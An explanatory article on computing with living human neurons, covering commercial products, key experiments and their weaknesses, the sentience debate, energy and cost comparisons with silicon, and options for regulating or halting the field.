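# Should computing with living neurons be tightly regulated or halted?

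## What is biological computing, and who is selling it?

Biological computing uses living neurons, connected to electronics, to process information. A computer sends small electrical pulses into nerve tissue in a dish, records the pulses the tissue gives off, and treats the recording as output. Two companies, Cortical Labs in Melbourne and FinalSpark in Switzerland, let customers do this over the internet with human neurons. Cortical Labs also sells the machine that keeps the neurons alive. The trade is small, but people already disagree about whether governments should restrict or stop it, mainly because larger and more brain-like tissue might one day be able to suffer.

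The field has several overlapping names. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Dresden University of Technology, reserves the phrase in its title for systems in which neurons perform a task and receive feedback on the result. It uses "organoid intelligence" for work with three-dimensional tissue, and "biocomputing" for anything that computes with biological material, including DNA and enzymes. Journalists and the companies mostly say "biocomputing" when they mean computing with neurons. The survey dates the first feedback experiments on cultured neurons to the early 2000s. Human neurons made from stem cells entered the field only in the late 2010s, and paying customers came later.

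### From a blood sample to a chip

An adult blood or skin cell normally doesn't turn into another type of cell. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reported a way to reprogram adult mouse cells into a state much like that of early embryonic cells, and a year later they and their colleagues did the same with human cells. These reprogrammed cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can multiply and turn into almost any type of cell. One small donation can therefore yield "an indefinite supply of neural cells", as Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, put it in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. All of these cells carry the donor's genes. Laboratories can also use donated IVF embryos or fetal tissue, but Cortical Labs uses donated blood.

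*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, describes the rest of the process. The researchers block a series of growth signals in the stem cells, which steers the cells towards becoming neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A different protocol yields neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. After 30 to 40 days they freeze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen. When a chip is ready, they thaw a vial, check that more than 90 per cent of the cells are alive, and place a tiny drop of them on the chip, which is coated with proteins that help neurons stick. Some chips first get a bed of 70,000 astrocytes, the cells that support neurons in the brain. A week later, the researchers add a drug for one day to stop any cells that are still dividing. The culture then matures for about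 two months at body temperature, while staff replace half of its nutrient fluid three times a week.

During those weeks the neurons grow branches, connect to one another and begin to fire. Nobody designs the wiring.

The chip underneath is a multielectrode array, a plate with, in this case, about 60 usable electrodes spread over a few square millimetres. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief voltage change, or spike. A nearby electrode detects the spike, and software records the electrode and the time. Electrodes can also deliver pulses of current, and the user chooses their strength, length and frequency. All information has to enter the culture as pulses at certain places and times and be read out from spikes.

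Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as *y = d(b(e(x)))*. The encoder *e* turns a piece of information *x* into a pattern of pulses, the biological network *b* responds with spikes, and the decoder *d* turns the spikes into an answer *y*. The encoder and decoder are ordinary software. The living network changes with its history, so the same pulses can produce a different response on a later trial.

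In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) worked from Dresden, using a culture of neurons in Melbourne to sort images of handwritten digits into zeros and ones. They shrank each image to a grid of four by four pixels and gave each pixel its own electrode. In the scheme that worked best, a pixel's brightness set the spacing of pulses in a short burst. A program trained beforehand on the culture's responses to known digits then read the spikes and named the digit. The culture then received pulses at 100 per second for a tenth of a second if the answer was right, or at 5 per second for four seconds if it was wrong.

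The training is closed-loop because that last step returns the result of the culture's activity to it as stimulation. The researchers kept the decoding program fixed during training so that any adaptation would take place in the tissue. They based their choice of signals on the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable. On this theory, orderly stimulation should strengthen whatever activity preceded it, and disorderly stimulation should disrupt it. Engineers call the two signals "reward" and "punishment" to describe their intended effects on the network, and the names are not evidence that the culture enjoys one or minds the other.

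### Flat layers, organoids and assembloids

Zhou and colleagues' procedure produces a flat culture, a thin layer of neurons spread across the electrodes. A neural organoid is three-dimensional. To make one, researchers let stem cells clump together in a nutrient medium, where they organise themselves into tissue with some of the cell types and layout of a developing brain. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, describes organoids as typically the size of a lentil, with several million cells. Most resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception. Because they have no blood vessels, nutrients cannot reach the middle, so the cells there die and growth stops at a few millimetres. The oldest organoids on record have lived in culture for five years.

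Researchers make an assembloid by fusing two or more organoids, usually of different brain regions, so that neurons grow from one into another. The first assembloids date from 2017. In 2025 a group joined four organoids into a chain that models how touch and pain signals travel from the body's periphery through the spinal cord to the cortex.

Cortical Labs uses flat cultures of neurons that, by its own description, "grow across a silicon chip". FinalSpark uses organoids. Neither company advertises assembloids, which so far are used in research on brain development and disease. Press coverage often blurs the difference between flat cultures and organoids, as do some official statements. *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal, calls Cortical Labs' flat culture a "2D brain organoid", and the partners behind the Singapore installation described below write of "brain-like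 organoids" although their machines are Cortical Labs' CL1s. This matters because arguments about suffering often depend on how closely a tissue resembles a brain, and an organoid resembles one more closely than a flat layer does.

### Sentience, consciousness and moral status

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Phenomenal consciousness is broader. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that being, even if nothing feels good or bad to it. A creature that saw a patch of grey and had no feelings about it would be conscious but not sentient. Some authors use "sentience" for any capacity for feeling.

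Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because others care about it. A family photograph has no moral status, even though burning it may wrong its owner, but on most views a dog does, because the dog itself can be hurt. People who worry about neural cultures mostly base moral status on sentience. They argue that if a tissue could suffer, its suffering would count, no matter who owned it.

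Cortical Labs' 2022 paper on cultured neurons and the video game Pong had "sentience" in its title, and other neuroscientists objected to the word in the same journal. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, scientists broadly agree that current organoids are not sentient in the sense of feeling pleasure or pain.

### What is on the market

The CL1 is a box that holds a culture on its chip, along with the pumps, filters, temperature control and computer the culture needs. It costs about $35,000. A rack of 30 costs $20,000 a unit, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*, and remote use of one unit costs $300 a week. The company promises that the box will keep neurons alive for up to six months. The tubing may limit this more than the cells do. The chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told Information Age in *this melbourne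 data centre runs on human brain cells* that staff must replace the tubing every five to six months but have kept cells alive for 500 days.

Customers can buy the hardware and grow their own cells, use a CL1 remotely, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. Remote users write code in a web browser through a service called Cortical Cloud. The code runs on one or more cultures in Melbourne, where the company has installed 120 CL1s since September 2025. Cortical Labs presented the site as a prototype "Bio Data Centre" in March 2026.

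Cortical Labs markets the CL1 to medical laboratories as a way to study disease and test drugs without animals. It also markets the same machine to programmers and technology firms as a new kind of computer, and Chong has named drones, robots and cybersecurity as possible uses.

Spichak writes that FinalSpark has rented out its Neuroplatform since 2023. Users write Python programs that stimulate organoids and record the response. They can also expose the tissue to dopamine and serotonin, which carry signals in the brain, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. An early Scientific American article gave the price as $500 a month. The Nuffield Council now puts it at around $1,000, with free access for selected research groups, including nine universities.

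Cortical Labs reportedly wants CL1 buyers to obtain ethical approval for their work, but FinalSpark does not require users to say what they plan to do with the organoids.

The newest installation is in Singapore. On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine), the data centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs showed a rack of 20 CL1s to about 80 guests. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it the first independently operated rack of its kind in the world. The university grows the cells under the neuroscientist Rickie Patani, and DayOne provides capital and infrastructure. The partners present the project as a way to expand AI with less electricity, but Stan (2026) points out that their announcement gave no energy figures.

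After a trial period at the university, the partners intend to move to one of DayOne's commercial data centres. DayOne says they are "exploring" a phased expansion to as many as 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approvals. In March, Chong hoped the large site would start to take shape around September 2026, but in August the partners had only the 20-unit prototype to show.

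Published figures for the number of neurons in a CL1 differ by a factor of four. Information Age gives about 200,000 per device, and Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work for Cortical Labs, seeded 200,000 on each chip that combined cortical and hippocampal neurons. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* and Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues give about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons in the Singapore rack, which also comes to 800,000 per unit. The higher figure may be a unit's capacity, since Scientific American's article on Doom says that a unit "can house" about 800,000 neurons and that the culture in the Doom demonstration had 200,000.

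So 800,000 is probably a capacity, and the company probably now puts in closer to 200,000 cells. The lower figure is also better sourced, because it comes from a laboratory protocol, whereas the Dresden group worked remotely and reported no count of its own. It is the number at seeding, though, and some of those cells may die in the following weeks.

On these figures, the Singapore rack holds between 4 and 16 million neurons, and 1,000 units would hold between 200 and 800 million. A human brain has about 86 billion. The neurons in a rack also do not form one large network, so adding units adds more small cultures without making any of them more like a brain. Each unit keeps its own culture, and only software could pass signals between them.

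### Four policies

The mildest option is to write no new rules for computing with living neurons. Existing rules on donated cells and laboratory safety would still apply.

Guidelines would add shared standards without legal penalties. The Nuffield Council recommends roughly this approach for organoid research in the United Kingdom. It wants best-practice guidance, records of organoid work at each institution and a review of what donors are told. It considers new legislation "premature".

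Under strict licensing, a company or laboratory would need a regulator's permission before growing, selling or renting neural tissue for computing. The regulator could attach conditions, such as a limit on the tissue's size or complexity, and withdraw the licence if the holder broke them.

A halt would ban the activity, either temporarily or permanently. A commercial moratorium, which some campaigners want, would stop the sale and rental of neural tissue as computing equipment but let regulated research continue. A wider halt would end the research too and, depending on its wording, could also stop experiments on learning, disease and drugs that use the same cultures and chips. Commerce and research are hard to separate with products such as the CL1. A university that rents one for a week to test an epilepsy drug is doing research, but it is also paying a company for time on living neurons.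 A commercial moratorium would therefore have to specify whether the seller's business or the customer's purpose determines if the rental is allowed.

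## What have cultured neurons been shown to do?

Researchers have used neural cultures to move the paddle in a video game, classify speech, Braille letters and handwritten digits, balance a virtual pole and steer a character through Doom. In each experiment the neurons worked between an encoder and a decoder, so a high score depends on all three. To find out how much the neurons contributed, researchers have to change or remove them and compare the scores.

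### DishBrain and Pong

Neuroscientists connected cultures to simulated bodies long before any company sold this as a service. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes an early culture that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. The best-known experiment came later, from Cortical Labs and several universities. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected flat cultures of mouse or human cortical neurons to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They called the system DishBrain and described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*.

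Eight electrodes in one part of the chip signalled the position of the ball. Which electrode was used depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it reached the paddle's side. Every hundredth of a second, software compared the firing in two other areas of the chip. More activity in one area moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The software had no trained parameters, but it did scale the two counts towards a common level because few cultures fire evenly.

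When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received pulses at random electrodes and random times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. If the free energy principle is right, a culture that receives random pulses after every miss should drift towards firing patterns that avoid misses. The Dresden digit experiment later reused these pulse rates and durations.

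Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the average rally, the number of hits before a miss, in the first five minutes of each session with that in the following fifteen. Some sessions were controls, which used chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, live cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, or random software noise in place of a culture. Only the mouse and human cultures that received the full game improved, and by the later period both had longer rallies than all three controls. Kidney cells, which do not fire, did not improve either. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the cultures' paddle without doing better, so extra movement does not explain the result.

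The improvement was statistically clear, but the standard of play was low. Human cultures began significantly worse than empty chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The paper defines a "long rally" as one with more than three hits, and its text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether human cultures ended up with more of these than empty chips. The experimenters did not randomise the sessions or blind themselves to the conditions while running them, although they hid the labels where they could before the final analysis.

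A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual signals. Another received silence instead of noise after a miss, and no signal after a hit. For a third, the ball kept bouncing after a miss. All three groups received the ball's position, but only the group with the usual signals improved during a session, so position alone is not enough to produce improvement.

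The extra pulses could still have changed the cultures' firing without serving as feedback. The paper acknowledges that the statistics of the stimulation differed between conditions, and it proposes a future test with stimulation unrelated to the game. This would be the most useful control. If cultures improved just as much when the same bursts arrived at arbitrary times, the bursts themselves would explain the improvement, regardless of their link to hits and misses.

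The conventional software contributed little to this result, since neither the encoder nor the decoder learned anything, so the change happened in the tissue. It is less clear that the change required neurons. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi used a non-living gel to control a simulated Pong paddle. Charged particles in the gel shift when current passes through it, and their distribution preserves a trace of the ball's earlier movements. Strong told Physics World that this "much simpler system" could perform similar tasks to biological networks. An improving Pong score is thus evidence that the material has some kind of memory, as many materials do.

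### The dispute over "sentience"

The DishBrain paper concluded that the cultured neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". It defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, without mentioning feeling.

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote that the Pong paper had drawn a widespread negative reaction from scientists and that this reaction was legitimate. Others had criticised the paper when it appeared. A writer on the sceptics' blog The NESS (2022) considered Pong a metaphor for the stimulation pattern and thought the word "sentience" was far more misleading. An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre (2022), a British press office for science, described the results as "simple (albeit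 interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary". They explained that everyday words have narrow technical meanings in the literature on the free energy principle. "Surprise", for example, is a quantity from information theory, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They pointed out that the published paper defined its terms, denied trying to create a media stir, and proposed that future papers include glossaries until the field agrees on a vocabulary.

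The reply does show that the paper never claimed to have found pain or pleasure. It is a weaker defence of the title, because many people who saw the title would never see the definition. The definition is also so broad that it arguably covers the gel. None of the experiment's measures, such as rally length or the disorder in the spikes, is evidence about whether the cultures felt anything, and the paper's use of the word should not count as evidence about whether the feedback might be unpleasant.

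### Reservoir computing

In DishBrain, the score could improve only if the tissue changed. Many other experiments use reservoir computing, which doesn't require the tissue to change. The engineer takes a system with complicated internal activity, called the reservoir, and trains only a simple program that reads that activity. The reservoir can be a simulated network, a physical material or a living culture. It has to combine its inputs in some way other than adding them, and for tasks that unfold over time it also has to keep a fading trace of earlier inputs.

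Suppose a culture can receive two pulses, *a* and *b*, each present (1) or absent (0), and the task is to answer 1 if exactly one arrives and 0 otherwise. A program that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results cannot do this. It needs a weight of 1 on each input to answer correctly when one pulse arrives alone, but then it answers 2 when both arrive.

Now the pulses pass through two neurons. The first fires once for every pulse, so its spike count is *n₁ = a + b*. The second fires only if both pulses arrive, so *n₂ = ab*. The formula *y = n₁ − 2n₂* gives 0 for no pulses, 1 for either pulse alone and 0 for both. The computer had to find two weights, 1 and −2. The neurons learned nothing, but they supplied the product *ab*, which the weighted sum of the inputs could not produce.

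Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human brain organoid as the reservoir. Electrodes deliver the input to the organoid and a computational layer decodes the response, according to the review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*. Cai and colleagues applied the system to speech recognition and to predicting the output of a nonlinear equation. Another review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, reports that accuracy on the speech task rose from about 51 to 78 per cent with training, and that the organoid's functional connections changed. The tissue may therefore have contributed to the improvement. The final 78 per cent measures the organoid and a trained program together, since the program is needed to identify sounds from the organoid's spikes.

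### Braille letters and handwritten digits

A Braille experiment on FinalSpark's platform included a comparison that most work of this kind lacks. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) mounted a touch sensor on a robot arm at the University of Bristol and slid it across all 26 Braille letters, 50 times each at five depths. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. The amount and timing of contact in a region determined the number, strength, length and delay of the pulses at its electrode. A standard classification program learned to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode over the next half second.

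With one organoid, the program was correct about 61 per cent of the time on average, compared with just under 4 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 83 per cent when the program received the spikes of three organoids together.

Liu and colleagues then gave the same program the stimulation settings with no organoid in between, and it scored 82 per cent. The pulses therefore already contained the information needed to tell the letters apart. Three organoids together passed on about as much of it as the program could use, while a single organoid lost a good part of it.

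The paper's case for the organoids rests on a test with noisy data. When the researchers corrupted half of the channels in four ways, the program scored between 55 and 67 per cent using the stimulation settings and between 68 and 83 per cent using the organoids' spikes. But they added the noise to the spike counts after recording them, so the test shows only that three recordings of the same letter contain useful redundancy. To show that living tissue can clean up a noisy signal, they would have had to corrupt the input before it reached the organoids. The organoids also did not learn, because the experiment gave them no feedback.

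The Dresden experiment with handwritten digits did use feedback. Schottlender and colleagues' best result was 95.6 per cent accuracy in telling zeros from ones, but their decoder had already reached 91.9 per cent before feedback began. The feedback therefore added at most about four percentage points, in the best of 55 sessions that used the same family of signals. With the other ways of encoding the images, accuracy fell once feedback started, in one case from 86 to 62 per cent. With four digits, the system reached 50.6 per cent, where guessing would give 25. All the sessions used a single culture, and the researchers warn against generalising to others.

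### Balancing a pole

The strongest evidence that feedback can improve an organoid's performance comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (preprint, December 2024; Cell Reports, 2026), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues tested mouse organoids on a classic engineering problem, keeping a hinged pole upright on a cart by moving the cart left and right.

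The researchers first stimulated individual neurons to see which others responded. They then chose two neurons to receive pulses whose rate indicated the pole's angle, and two whose firing would push the cart. A separate set of 5 to 12 neurons received training signals. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If average performance over the last five attempts fell below the average over the last twenty, the organoid received a training signal, a short burst of pulses, before the next attempt. In one condition, the computer chose which neurons to stimulate at random. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning program chose them, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement. A third condition had no training signal.

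The preprint covers 16 organoids and more than 125 hours of recording, divided into cycles of about 15 minutes. Robbins and colleagues called a cycle proficient if its better attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1 per cent of a random controller's results. Organoids were proficient in 22.8 per cent of cycles with adaptive training, 4.4 per cent with random training and 2.3 per cent with no training.

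UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives a more striking comparison, 46 per cent against 4.5 per cent. In the preprint, the roughly 45 per cent figure comes from separate runs that used adaptive training throughout. The comparison between 22.8 and 4.4 per cent is fairer because it comes from experiments that alternated between conditions.

Even in that comparison, the random bursts went to five neurons and the adaptive bursts to two, so the number of neurons might explain part of the gap. Some of the skill also came from finding a circuit that already suited the task. If an organoid never balanced the pole for ten seconds in its first cycle, the researchers picked different input and output neurons. The strength of the direct connections between the chosen neurons accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the best performance across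 experiments.

Unlike in the Braille experiment, no trained decoder translated the spikes. The organoid also received no training signal while it was balancing the pole, so the improvement within a cycle did depend on a change in the tissue. But a software program searched for the right change. Robbins describes the program as an "artificial coach", and without its choice of signals, the organoid seldom became proficient.

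### Finding food in a grid

Zhou and colleagues used cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The encoder sent one signal if the smell of food was strongest to the left, another if it was strongest straight ahead, and a third if it was strongest to the right or behind. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. A three-line program could solve this task by turning towards the smell, or moving forward if the smell was straight ahead.

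The researchers tested 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings on 26 cultures, over more than 4,000 hours. They repeated the 64 most promising combinations four times each and found 12 that consistently showed learning. With these settings, the cultures scored significantly higher than a Deep Q-network, a standard learning program, given the same number of practice steps. The longest trials had 150 steps, while such programs normally train for many thousands. The result suggests that a well-tuned culture can learn a very simple task quickly, but the researchers did not compare the two after long training.

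### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video in which a culture of human neurons appeared to control a character in Doom. The character wandered corridors and shot at enemies, but it played clumsily and died often, Scientific American reported. No paper accompanied the video. The best account is *doom-neuron*, the code and notes published by Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software.

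In DishBrain, people chose the code that translated the game into pulses in advance, whereas in Doom an artificial neural network learned it. This network, Cole's encoder, received the screen image and chose the electrodes, strength and frequency of the pulses. A reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the encoder to make choices that were followed by reward more likely. The decoder calculated a weighted sum of the spikes and turned it into a movement or a shot. By default, the decoder's weights could also change during training.

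In this arrangement, the software could do all the learning. An encoder could learn which pulses reliably make the culture fire in the pattern for "turn left", and then learn when to turn left, while the neurons only relayed its signals.

Cole rejects this reading for two reasons. The system did not learn when it received random spikes or none in place of the real ones, and performance still improved when Cole froze the encoder. The first result shows only that the signal has to pass through the culture, since cutting an ordinary cable would also stop the learning. The second is more relevant, but the notes include no figures for it and no record of whether the decoder was also frozen. If it was not, changes in the decoder might explain the improvement.

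Buntz (2026) takes the sceptical side in the trade magazine article *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, in part for poor reasons. Buntz quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts making the decisions itself. But Cole was describing an optional, more complex decoder, not the simple one in the video, and suspected that artificial spikes in the test software had caused the problem. Buntz also quotes a line in the code saying that the CL1 "performs NO computation", but that line describes a program that passes pulses and spikes back and forth, so it doesn't show what the neurons do.

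Buntz still seems right that nobody has shown that the neurons learned to play. A convincing test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder and measure whether the score keeps rising, then repeat the experiment with a fixed simulated network in place of the culture.

### What "learning" has meant so far

Zhou and colleagues define learning as a change in the biological network that improves measured performance. The Pong and pole-balancing results probably meet this definition, as does the food search under its best settings. This modest standard leaves out much of what people expect of a learner.

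The effects are small or confined to easy tasks. Even with continuous adaptive training, organoids failed to reach proficiency at balancing the pole in more than half of their cycles. The effects also fade quickly. In DishBrain, cultures improved within a 20-minute session but did not reliably carry the improvement over to later days, and Kagan and colleagues write that the cultures seemed to relearn the task each time. After 45 minutes of rest, the Santa Cruz organoids' performance had returned to its starting level.

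None of these experiments trained a culture on one task and then tested it on another, so there is no evidence that learning transfers between tasks. Researchers also lack common tests for comparing systems. A team at UC Santa Cruz (2025) has $1.9 million from the US National Science Foundation to develop such tests, partly to watch for signs of emerging consciousness.

Researchers have proposed using more elaborate tissue to remedy forgetting. Kagan and colleagues suggested other types of neuron or more complex structures, and Zhou and colleagues have since combined cortical and hippocampal cells. David Haussler, a leader of the Santa Cruz project, thinks that lasting improvement will probably require organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. If he is right, cultures that compute better will also be more like brains.

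## Could living neurons become cheaper than silicon?

People who fear suffering on a very large scale assume that neural tissue could become a cheap way to compute. A firm would keep billions of neurons working around the clock only if they did a job more cheaply than chips or did one that chips can't do. Today's cultures are far more expensive than chips. Companies promote them largely as a way to save electricity, but on a rough estimate electricity makes up less than one per cent of the cost of running a culture. Engineers have ideas for removing some of the obstacles but no method for removing others, and silicon keeps improving.

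### The 20-watt argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Schottlender and colleagues compare it with El Capitan, the world's most powerful supercomputer in February 2026, which draws 29.6 megawatts and performs about 1.7 exaflops, or 1.7 billion billion arithmetic operations per second. They estimate that the brain performs roughly one exaflop. On these figures, the supercomputer uses about 850,000 times as much energy per operation. FinalSpark (2023) cites an estimate by Kwabena Boahen of Stanford University that matching the brain in silicon would take 10 megawatts. The largest estimate is in National Geographic, which attributes to research at Johns Hopkins University the idea that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times".

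The argument shows that physics allows very capable computing on 20 watts, since brains do it. The exact ratios are much less certain. Neurons do not perform arithmetic on numbers, so the brain's "one exaflop" is a conversion that depends on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues advise against comparing neurons and chips in operations per watt, partly because nobody yet knows how neurons compute.

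The brain's 20 watts also exclude the energy used by the lungs, heart, gut and kidneys, which supply it with oxygen and sugar, keep it warm and remove its waste. A culture needs machines to do this. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of unconventional computing materials, concludes that the overhead of life support offsets the tissue's energy advantage. In *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) likewise argue that any claimed saving has to account for maintaining the culture, recording from it, stimulating it and running the digital controls.

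The companies have seldom published this accounting. Cortical Labs' sales page advertises the CL1 as "Low power, to the extreme" but gives no energy figure, and neither does the Singapore announcement.

### Neurons per watt

Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with most readings between 18 and 24. According to Stan, Cortical Labs gives a figure of about 25 watts, while its chief executive told Information Age that the figure was 30 watts. ChannelLife reports that a full rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 28 to 33 watts per unit.

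If a CL1 draws 25 watts and holds 200,000 to 800,000 neurons, it supports 8,000 to 32,000 neurons per watt. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and uses 20 watts, so it supports 4.3 billion neurons per watt, or 130,000 to 540,000 times as many. Chips that simulate networks of spiking neurons also support more neurons per watt than the CL1, according to figures in *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025).

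| System | Neurons | Power | Neurons per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1, low estimate | 200,000 living | 25 W | 8,000 |
| CL1, high estimate | 800,000 living | 25 W | 32,000 |
| Intel's Loihi 2 chip | 1 million simulated | 1 W | 1 million |
| IBM's TrueNorth chip | 1 million simulated | 0.065 W | 15 million |
| Human brain | 86 billion living | 20 W | 4.3 billion |

The table doesn't prove that Loihi 2 computes more per watt than a CL1, because a simulated neuron is far simpler than a living one. It does show that a CL1 keeps little of the brain's energy efficiency. If a cultured neuron uses about as much energy as a neuron in a brain, the whole culture in a CL1 needs between 50 and 190 millionths of a watt. Practically all of the CL1's 25 watts goes to the pumps, heating, electrodes and built-in computer.

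Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 107,500 to 430,000 CL1s, which would cost $2 billion to $9 billion even at the bulk price. The units would draw 2.7 to 10.8 megawatts. The upper figure is about the same as the 10 megawatts that FinalSpark gives for silicon.

The overhead is mostly fixed, though, so extra neurons would add almost nothing to power use. A CL1 with 25 million neurons would match Loihi 2's neurons per watt, and a handful of organoids with several million cells each would supply that many. The easiest way to improve the energy figures is therefore to put more tissue in each box, probably three-dimensional tissue. This would help a customer only if the extra neurons did extra computing.

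### What one task costs

A machine that uses little power isn't necessarily efficient. A pocket calculator draws much less power than a CL1, but that doesn't make it suitable for running AI. Stan compares the Singapore rack's kilowatt or less with the hundred kilowatts of a dense AI rack, and Zhou and colleagues compare 22.7 watts with roughly 600 for a workstation with a graphics processor. Neither comparison accounts for how much work each machine does.

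The food search in a grid, in which cultures steered a simulated agent, allows a rough estimate of energy use. In the version with rests, a culture played five rounds of 30 moves, with two-minute breaks between rounds. Under the best settings, the signal for each move lasted two to four seconds and the feedback lasted twice as long as the signal, so a move took 6 to 12 seconds. The five rounds therefore took about 23 to 38 minutes, including breaks. At 22.7 watts, that is 31 to 52 kilojoules.

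The competing program, a Deep Q-network with only eight units in its hidden layer, needed at least four times as many rounds to reach the same score. But a network that small needs very little arithmetic for each move, and a modern processor performs billions of operations per second. Even if inefficient software took ten seconds on a 600-watt workstation, it would use 6 kilojoules, between a ninth and a fifth of the energy the culture used. This comparison excludes the energy used to grow the neurons for three months.

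The culture's advantage in this experiment was that it learned from fewer attempts. That could be valuable where attempts are slow or expensive, for example with a physical robot that can't practise in a fast simulation. Hon Weng Chong of Cortical Labs argues this in NUS Medicine's announcement, saying that biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse". The evidence is still limited. Deep Q-networks date from 2013 and are notorious for needing a lot of data, so learning from fewer attempts than one of them doesn't show that the culture can beat the best software.

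The result for cost is similar. The table shows the estimated yearly cost of running one CL1 continuously, assuming that the machine lasts five years and each culture six months. The machine's bulk price of $20,000 comes from HotHardware. In Landymore's *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Chong says that staff remove the fluid around the neurons every 24 hours, so the labour figure includes daily care. The wage, the electricity price and the price of a culture are guesses.

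| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $20,000 over five years | $4,000 |
| Labour | 10 minutes a day at $40 an hour | $2,400 |
| Cultures | two, at $500 each | $1,000 |
| Electricity | 25 W at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $33 |

The total is about $7,400 a year, or 85 cents an hour. Renting from Cortical Labs at $300 a week costs about $1.80 an hour. At 300 to 600 moves an hour, a thousand moves in the grid cost between $1.40 and $6. A $50 hobbyist computer running a three-line program could make thousands of the same moves per second without errors.

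Electricity makes up less than half a per cent of a culture's total cost, so a culture that needed none would hardly be cheaper. For silicon, the main cost is hardware. On the same assumptions, a graphics processor that cost $30,000 and drew one kilowatt would cost $6,000 a year in hardware and about $1,300 in power. To be cheaper than silicon, neurons would have to do the work of expensive chips, because saving the chips' electricity would not be enough.

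### Training, variation and fatigue

Artificial neural networks became useful once engineers had a dependable way to train them. Backpropagation, the standard method, starts from the error in the network's answer and calculates how much each connection contributed to it. The program then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process millions of times. This is possible because every connection is a number in memory that the program can read and change.

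Nobody can read or set the connections in a living culture this way. Barros and colleagues write that living networks have no directly accessible counterpart to this kind of training. Experimenters can only send in pulses or chemicals and hope the network changes as they want. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told Spichak that mastering training is the field's biggest challenge.

The grid experiment gives an idea of the current state of the art. Guessing would produce the correct move 33 per cent of the time. With the top 1 per cent of settings, cultures improved from 39 per cent in the first round to 53 per cent in the fifth, though some of their success may be luck because these settings were the best from a large search. With the top 10 per cent, cultures improved only from 35 to 42 per cent, and with the bottom 1 per cent they fell from 21 to 16 per cent.

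A better theory of how neurons change their connections might solve this, as might chemical signals such as dopamine or software coaches like the one at Santa Cruz. AI could also speed up the search. FinalSpark has connected its platform to a large language model that designs and runs experiments on the organoids, and Jordan considers its research about as good as what people would have done with the same tools.

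A method that works on one culture may fail on the next. Two chips of the same model behave alike, but *Beyond Silicon* points out that no two organoids have the same structure or wiring. A single culture also changes as it ages. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a review published in August 2026, lists the quality and consistency of cultures and the reproducibility of findings among the field's unsolved problems. Zhou and colleagues have made some progress. They found their best settings with one group of cultures, then saw learning again when they applied those settings to different cultures. Standardised cell manufacturing should also help.

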